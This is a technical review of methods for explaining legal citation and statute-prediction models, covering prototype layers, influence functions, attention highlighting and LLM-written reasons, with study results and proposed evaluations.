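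Each passage should appear with every type of display, but to different lawyers, so that no display gets the harder passages. Each lawyer would then judge three wrong suggestions with each display that includes a suggestion, so 40 lawyers would give 120 of these judgments per display. If lawyers rejected 50% of wrong suggestions with one display and 65% with another, the difference would be about 2.4 times its standard error, and less after allowing for repeated answers from the same people. Forty lawyers would be barely enough to detect even this fairly large difference.

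Researchers should report citation accuracy and error detection separately, because one can improve while the other gets worse. The numbers below are invented and based on the assumptions that a lawyer who rejects a wrong suggestion finds the right citation, and that one who rejects a right suggestion ends up with a wrong one.

| Measure | Suggestion only | Suggestion and prototypes |
|---|---|---|
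| Right suggestions accepted | 80% | 95% |
| Wrong suggestions rejected | 50% | 35% |
| Correct final citations | 72.5% | 80% |

The prototypes increase accuracy here only because most suggestions are right. If the model were right 40% of the time, as it might be for rare provisions, the same behaviour would lower the share of correct citations from 62% to 59%.

Luo and colleagues' claim is about the second row. The results would support it only if lawyers rejected more wrong suggestions with prototypes than with the suggestion alone, without also rejecting more right ones. If random passages citing the same provision worked equally well, the benefit would come from reading relevant examples, whether or not the model had used them.

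Researchers should test simulatability in a separate task after the main test. The lawyer would study a suggestion and its explanation, then see an edited version of the passage and predict whether the model will still suggest the same provision. The screen wouldn't show contributions for the edited passage, so she couldn't answer by adding them up. In the invented overtime example, the model keeps suggesting § 1988, so a lawyer who predicts that it will drop the provision understands the law but not how the model behaves. Researchers should count "can't tell" answers separately so that they don't mistake a greater willingness to guess for better understanding.

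Lawyers could also rate the prototypes. *ProtoSSL* (2026), a study of heart recordings, asked separately whether a prototype was a good example of the diagnosis and whether it was a convincing match for the new recording. If lawyers found the matches behind wrong suggestions as convincing as those behind right ones, comparing the passages would be a poor way to catch the model's errors, and lawyers would need to read the provision itself.

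## Choosing between a prototype layer and other explanations

No published study seems to have compared prototypes with other explanations on the same legal citations. The alternatives are to trace a prediction to training cases, highlight sentences in the input, or have a language model write an explanation. Most of the evidence comes from the related tasks of predicting the outcome of a case and identifying the statutes that fit a set of facts.

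### Tracing a prediction to earlier cases

Josef Valvoda and Ryan Cotterell object in *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models* that most explanations in legal AI highlight parts of the facts, whereas lawyers argue from earlier cases. Their method takes an ordinary trained classifier, with no prototype layer, and estimates how much each training case affected a prediction.

The obvious way to measure this is to remove a case, retrain the model and see what changes. With more than 8,000 training cases, that would take more than 8,000 rounds of training. Valvoda and Cotterell instead use influence functions, which estimate the effect of giving one training case slightly more weight. For a training case z and a new case z′,

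influence = −∇ℓ(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)

Here ℓ is the loss on one case, ∇ℓ measures how that loss changes with each model parameter, and H describes the curvature of the whole training loss. Extra weight on z would shift the parameters by −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z), and multiplying that shift by ∇ℓ(z′) gives the change in the loss on the new case. A negative result means z helps the model predict the new case correctly.

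They applied this to judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The models read only the facts and predict which articles of the European Convention the state breached. The judges' citations appear in a separate section of reasoning, so Valvoda and Cotterell could compare the most influential training cases with the precedents that the judges used. They sorted those precedents by outcome:

| | Court now finds a breach | Court now finds no breach |
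|---|---|---|
| Earlier case found a breach | Applied, positive | Distinguished, positive |
| Earlier case found no breach | Distinguished, negative | Applied, negative |

They also separated cited precedents, which the judge names, from claimed precedents, which are all earlier cases where the applicant invoked the same articles. There are 643,377 applied positive pairs of cases for claimed precedents and 2,012 for cited ones. The "applied" label is rough, because a case the judge cites only for a definition counts as applied if the outcomes match.

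The next table gives Spearman's correlation between influence and precedent, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The simple models predict only whether there was a breach, while the joint models also distinguish whether a claim failed or nobody invoked the article.

| Model | F1 | Applied positive, cited | Applied positive, claimed | Distinguished positive, claimed | All precedent |
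|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, BERT | 0.64 | 0.013 | 0.148 | −0.012 | 0.137 |
| Simple, LEGAL-BERT | 0.67 | 0.013 | 0.180 | −0.026 | 0.157 |
| Joint, BERT | 0.66 | 0.008 | 0.079 | 0.020 | 0.084 |
| Joint, LEGAL-BERT | 0.68 | 0.008 | 0.078 | 0.020 | 0.085 |

The highest correlation is only 0.180, and the models make almost no use of distinguished precedent. Higher accuracy doesn't bring a model closer to the judges either, since the most accurate model has a lower overall correlation than the least accurate one. The models also don't seem to rely on precedents that fit their own, sometimes mistaken, predictions. When Valvoda and Cotterell redefined precedent to match the predicted outcomes, the best overall correlation fell from 0.157 to 0.032. They doubt that more data would help, because the simple model did worse on distinguished negative precedent for the articles with the most training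 cases.

Their conclusion that the models don't use precedent as judges do is probably right, but the correlations need careful reading. Cited precedents are so rare that even a model that ranked every one of them first would score low. If the calculation pools all pairs of cases, the highest possible correlation for applied positive citations is about 0.09, so 0.013 is not as low as it seems. The 0.180 may be less impressive than it looks, because any classifier tends to learn a "breach" prediction from training cases labelled "breach", whatever their legal connection. Ley and colleagues also point out that influence estimates can fail to match the results of retraining, and can change with the size of the network or the order of the training data.

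For a citation model, influence functions would cover every training passage, including the thousands that never became prototypes, and would work on a classifier already in use. But they identify passages that affected the score for § 1988 only by shaping the model's parameters during training, whereas the model uses prototypes directly to calculate that score.

### Highlighting sentences with the help of the statute

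*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, 2025) explains a prediction with sentences from the input. The model reads the facts of a case and predicts which of 100 sections of the Indian Penal Code apply, or which of ten articles of the European Convention the applicant invoked.

The model encodes every sentence and the text of every statute. For each statute, it turns the statute's embedding into a query q and each sentence's embedding into a key k, both with 100 numbers. The attention weight of sentence j is

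weight = exp(q·kⱼ / 10) / Σ exp(q·kᵢ / 10)

so sentences that match the statute get more weight. As in the diagnosis model of van Aken and colleagues, each label gets its own weighted sum, which a small network turns into a yes or no. The model does this three times per statute with different learned settings and displays the top sentence from each, so an explanation has at most three sentences. For the section on cruelty by a husband, it picked out sentences describing a man who harassed his wife for a larger dowry.

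Macro-F1 was 0.763 on the ten articles and 0.355 on the 100 sections. Replacing the statutes' embeddings with random numbers lowered these scores to 0.692 and 0.322, so the wording of the law helped on both. In Luo and colleagues' citation model, pulling passages towards the statute's text lowered accuracy on non-procedural provisions. Attention may avoid that problem, because the statute only guides the choice of sentences and the passage doesn't have to resemble the statute's text.

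To test the explanations, Pawar and colleagues deleted the highlighted sentences in one run and kept nothing else in another:

| Predictions that stayed the same | Indian Penal Code | European Convention |
|---|---|---|
| With only the highlighted sentences | 70.9% | 90.2% |
| With everything except the highlighted sentences | 57.0% | 87.8% |

On the European cases, the highlighted sentences were hardly more useful than the rest of the text. Pawar and colleagues suggest this is because long case descriptions are repetitive, which is plausible, but they didn't test random sentences for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the 90.2% depends on choosing the right sentences. The attention weights also aren't contributions in the sense that a prototype layer's are, because a hidden layer lies between them and the score.

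A highlighting method can pass faithfulness tests and still fail to satisfy lawyers. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, extracted fragments from European human rights cases to explain a classifier's predictions. The fragments scored well on faithfulness but differed substantially from the reasons that legal experts gave, although the expert check covered only ten cases. The fault lies with the classifier, and a faithful explanation should reveal that fault.

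### Asking a language model for its reasons

Pawar and colleagues also gave two language models, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o mini, a statute's text and a summary of the case, and asked whether the statute applied and why. On 1,000 of the Indian cases, the better language model reached a macro-F1 of 0.269, compared with 0.331 for the attention model. Both language models are small by current standards, and neither was trained on the task.

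Prompting is attractive because a new or amended statute can be added to the prompt without retraining the model. In these experiments, however, the attention model first chose the three or five most likely statutes from a fixed list, and the language model considered only those, so a new statute would never have reached the prompt. To avoid retraining, a developer needs a way to find candidate statutes that doesn't depend on a fixed list.

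The co-authors rated the written reasons for correctly predicted statutes on a scale from 0 to 2, and the averages ranged from 1.75 to 1.88. They didn't rate the reasons for incorrect predictions, so the ratings can't show whether the reasons would help a lawyer catch a mistake.

For the PROSLEX dataset of Indian criminal cases, Adhikary and colleagues had two legal experts mark the words in each case that made a statute apply, which produced 7,450 marked passages. The two experts' markings overlapped by an average of 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a senior expert settled the cases where they differed most, about 37% of the total.

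The most accurate system was InLegalBERT, a small encoder trained on Indian legal text, with a reported macro-F1 of 0.82, but it does not explain its predictions. The language models in the table below were instructed to reason step by step and did produce explanations. Experts rated 49 explanations from each model on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Language model | Reported macro-F1 | Average rating | Explanations rated 4 |
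|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.75 | 3.91 | 47 |
| DeepSeek | 0.73 | 3.83 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.66 | 3.51 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.57 | 3.16 | 38 |

The scores for the seven statutes average 0.79 for InLegalBERT and 0.73 for GPT-4. Both averages are slightly below the reported figures, but InLegalBERT still scores higher. Much stronger language models have since appeared, so it may no longer lead.

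The ratings are very high, partly because the experts rated how well each explanation supported the statute the model had predicted, so a well-argued explanation for a wrong prediction could earn a 4. In one puzzling example, an explanation about extra compensation under a land law received a 4 as support for the section on destroying evidence of a crime. The table may have a misprint, but the example is a reason not to rely on small differences between the models.

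GPT-4 also gave a poor reason for a correct prediction. It predicted the section on rioting in a case about a disturbance at a hospital, but it pointed to a scuffle. The experts pointed to the allegation that the appellant had led a group that assaulted a doctor and threatened other staff, which is much closer to the legal definition of rioting. GPT-4's reason is legally weak, but it might accurately describe what drove the prediction, and the ratings don't show whether it does.

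### Why a fluent reason may not be the model's reason

A language model writes its explanation the same way it writes its answer, by producing likely words one after another. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) stresses that this process has no access to information about how the model reached the prediction. In Pawar and colleagues' prompts, the model is told to answer "Yes" or "No" first and explain second, so the explanation can't have influenced the answer. In their step-by-step version, the model is told to list features shared by the case and the statute before answering, so the list can influence the answer but isn't guaranteed to.

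Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested whether a model's legal verdicts depend on the authority it cites. In one experiment, they gave six open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters the facts of a human rights case and asked whether the state had breached Article 8, on private life. They then kept the facts the same and asked about Article 3, on torture. The models cited the right article in at least 80% of their explanations, but the verdict changed in only 31% to 59% of cases. Some of those changes may be noise, because rewording the question without changing its meaning also changed 14% to 23% of verdicts in the five models tested that way.

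An unchanged verdict can be correct, since the same facts can breach both articles or neither. In another experiment, Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe" and left the surrounding text unchanged. The models changed their choice of legal holding at most 21.7% of the time, but the remaining text may have been enough to identify the right one. Each comparison used about 30 cases per model. The results show that naming an authority is weak evidence of relying on it, but they don't show how often the stated reasons are false.

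A model's written reasons can help predict its behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that seeing a language model's explanations made other models 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points more accurate at predicting its answers to related questions. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a study of 12 open models in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on how developers had trained a model than on its size. A legal team would therefore have to test the model it uses. If the model suggests § 1988 "because the client won a civil rights claim", the team can change the claim to unpaid overtime and see whether the suggestion disappears.

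### Training a prototype model to imitate a language model

In *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026) use a separate system, ProtoSurE, to explain a language model. It appears to be a later version of the system in *Learning to Explain*, mentioned above for its agreement rate of nearly 90%. The language model first classifies a set of texts. ProtoSurE then learns to reproduce those classifications, right or wrong, so nobody has to supply correct labels.

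The method splits a text into sentences, compares each one with every prototype by cosine similarity, and adds up the sentences' contributions to each class. In the paper's example, a hotel review begins by praising a spotless room. That sentence has a similarity of 0.92 to a prototype about cleanliness, whose weight for "positive" is 0.95, so it contributes 0.87. Sentences about the staff and the breakfast add 0.70 and 0.45. The total is 2.02 for "positive" and 0.45 for "negative".

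ProtoSurE can also use scores for the words that mattered most to the language model to steer its own attention towards them, but this raised average agreement by less than one percentage point. Beyond a certain point, adding more examples also made little difference. On hotel reviews, ProtoSurE matched one Llama model 96.5% of the time after 128 examples and 98.4% after 1,024.

Agreement averages nearly 90%, but ranges from 98.6% on hotel reviews with one model to 70.2% on encyclopedia entries with another. On consumer complaints, probably the closest of the four to legal text, reported agreement ranges from 80.1% to 87.0%.

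Wei and colleagues also deleted the sentences that ProtoSurE ranked highest and measured how far the language model's confidence fell. Across the three models in their main table, the average drop was 0.192, compared with 0.138 for the best of four standard methods that score individual words. With GPT-4o mini on hotel reviews, both drops were close to zero, at 0.005 for ProtoSurE and 0.004 for the model's own explanations.

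### Why imitation reopens the question of faithfulness

ProtoSurE's contributions describe ProtoSurE exactly, but they may not describe the language model. The deletion test shows that ProtoSurE can find sentences that matter to the language model, but it can't show that the language model compares them with anything like a "cleanliness" prototype.

Both of Rudin's objections apply here. Users can't tell which explanations are wrong, and two models can agree for different reasons. Software can partly address the first problem by comparing the models' outputs and withholding the explanation when they differ. Agreement for different reasons is harder to detect. A language model might suggest § 1988 because the client won a civil rights claim, while its imitator responds only to the words "attorney's fee". Their answers would match on every ordinary fee request. The overtime edit would reveal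 the difference, since the language model should drop § 1988 and the imitator would keep it. Developers should measure agreement on edited passages as well as ordinary ones.

Agreement can also be misleadingly high when there are many provisions. If a language model suggests three of 45 provisions for a passage, an imitator that always predicts "no" agrees with it on the other 42, or 93% of the decisions. Agreement on the provisions the language model suggested is more useful.

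ProtoSurE's prototypes also differ from the text displayed for them. They start as cluster centres and then move during training, and the software illustrates each one with the nearest training sentence. Koulogeorge and colleagues found the same gap in earlier networks. A lawyer would therefore see only an approximation of a prototype, which itself belongs to a surrogate for the model being explained.

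### Building prototypes into the language model

Ley and colleagues avoid the second model by making prototypes part of the language model. Their design, called PRISM, is the one described earlier that splits each word's score into contributions from prototypes and a residual. It compares the model's internal state z with thousands of learned prototypes, sets negative similarities to zero and keeps only the highest. If W is the matrix that turns z into word scores, aᵢ is the similarity to prototype pᵢ and r is the residual, then

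Wz = Σ aᵢ(Wpᵢ) + Wr

Each prototype adds a fixed pattern of word scores, scaled by its similarity to the input. One loss term keeps the residual small, and another keeps the prototypes close to real training contexts. In a small model trained on children's stories, removing the prototypes damaged predictions far more than removing the residual.

The researchers trained PRISM models with 130 million to 1.6 billion parameters and compared them with ordinary models of the same size on seven standard tests. After training on one collection of web text, the largest PRISM model averaged 48.95% and its ordinary counterpart 48.89%. On another collection, the PRISM model averaged 47.32% and the ordinary model 49.67%, and PRISM needed five times as much training text to catch up. The prototypes added 1.7% to the largest model's parameter count and slowed training by about 3%.

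PRISM also reduces the computation needed to trace predictions to training data. Ley and colleagues calculate influence only through the prototypes, and they do most of the computation in advance and store the results. This was about 470 times faster than a standard method applied to the whole network, and the two methods' rankings of training examples overlapped substantially. A similar shortcut could make Valvoda and Cotterell's approach practical for much larger legal collections, but nobody has tried it.

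Prototypes inside the model also allow direct experiments. Ley and colleagues suppressed 86 of 16,384 prototypes associated with sexual content. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average score for such content fell from 0.668 to 0.154, and the quality of the writing hardly changed, according to another language model that judged 50,000 pairs of texts. In a legal model, a developer could suppress a prototype and check whether the draft still cites § 1988.

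There are serious obstacles to using this prototype layer to explain citations. It explains one word or part of a word at a time, and many prototypes capture the form of a text. One of them favours years such as 1945 and 1941. When a model writes "1988" after a section sign, the leading prototype might represent four-digit numbers and have no connection to attorney's fees, the subject of that section. The prototypes also sit only at the output, so they don't show how the earlier layers computed z.

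A law firm cannot easily add a prototype layer to a model it already has. When Ley and colleagues attached prototypes to a finished model, the prototypes' closeness to real training contexts scored at most 0.473, compared with 0.987 when training from scratch. The largest model they trained is also far smaller than the systems that lawyers now use.

### Matching the method to the need

A prototype layer makes most sense when the list of provisions is short and stable and someone has time to inspect the stored passages. It is a poor choice for rare authorities, which have few passages to store. The attention model of Pawar and colleagues also tended to score lower on sections with fewer training cases. A search over the text of all provisions doesn't need past examples, and a language model can then assess the results.

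When a tool suggests a provision during drafting, the lawyer mostly needs to know which sentence prompted the suggestion and whether the provision supports that sentence. Highlighting helps her find the sentence, and reading the provision's text helps her judge the support. Developers could combine highlighting with prototypes by comparing only the highlighted sentences, instead of the whole passage, with stored examples.

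The recommendations below are inferences from these neighbouring tasks.

| Need | What to try first | Main cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing a fixed set of provisions | A prototype layer with real passages and one linear final layer, plus influence functions to trace faults to training data | Retraining when the list changes, and possibly some accuracy | Shared wording can look like legal support |
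| Finding rare authorities | A search over the text of all provisions, followed by a language model that reads each candidate | One query per candidate, and a lawyer's time to read the results | The search can miss differently worded provisions, and the model can argue fluently for a wrong one |
| Drafting | A citation model that highlights sentences in the draft, with the full provision beside them | Labelled training passages | The model might make the same suggestion without the highlighted sentences |
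| Checking a general model's suggestion | Reading the authority, then changing a decisive fact and asking again; an imitation such as ProtoSurE only for monitoring large numbers of suggestions | A lawyer's time and repeated queries | The written reason may not have affected the answer, and an imitation can agree for different reasons |
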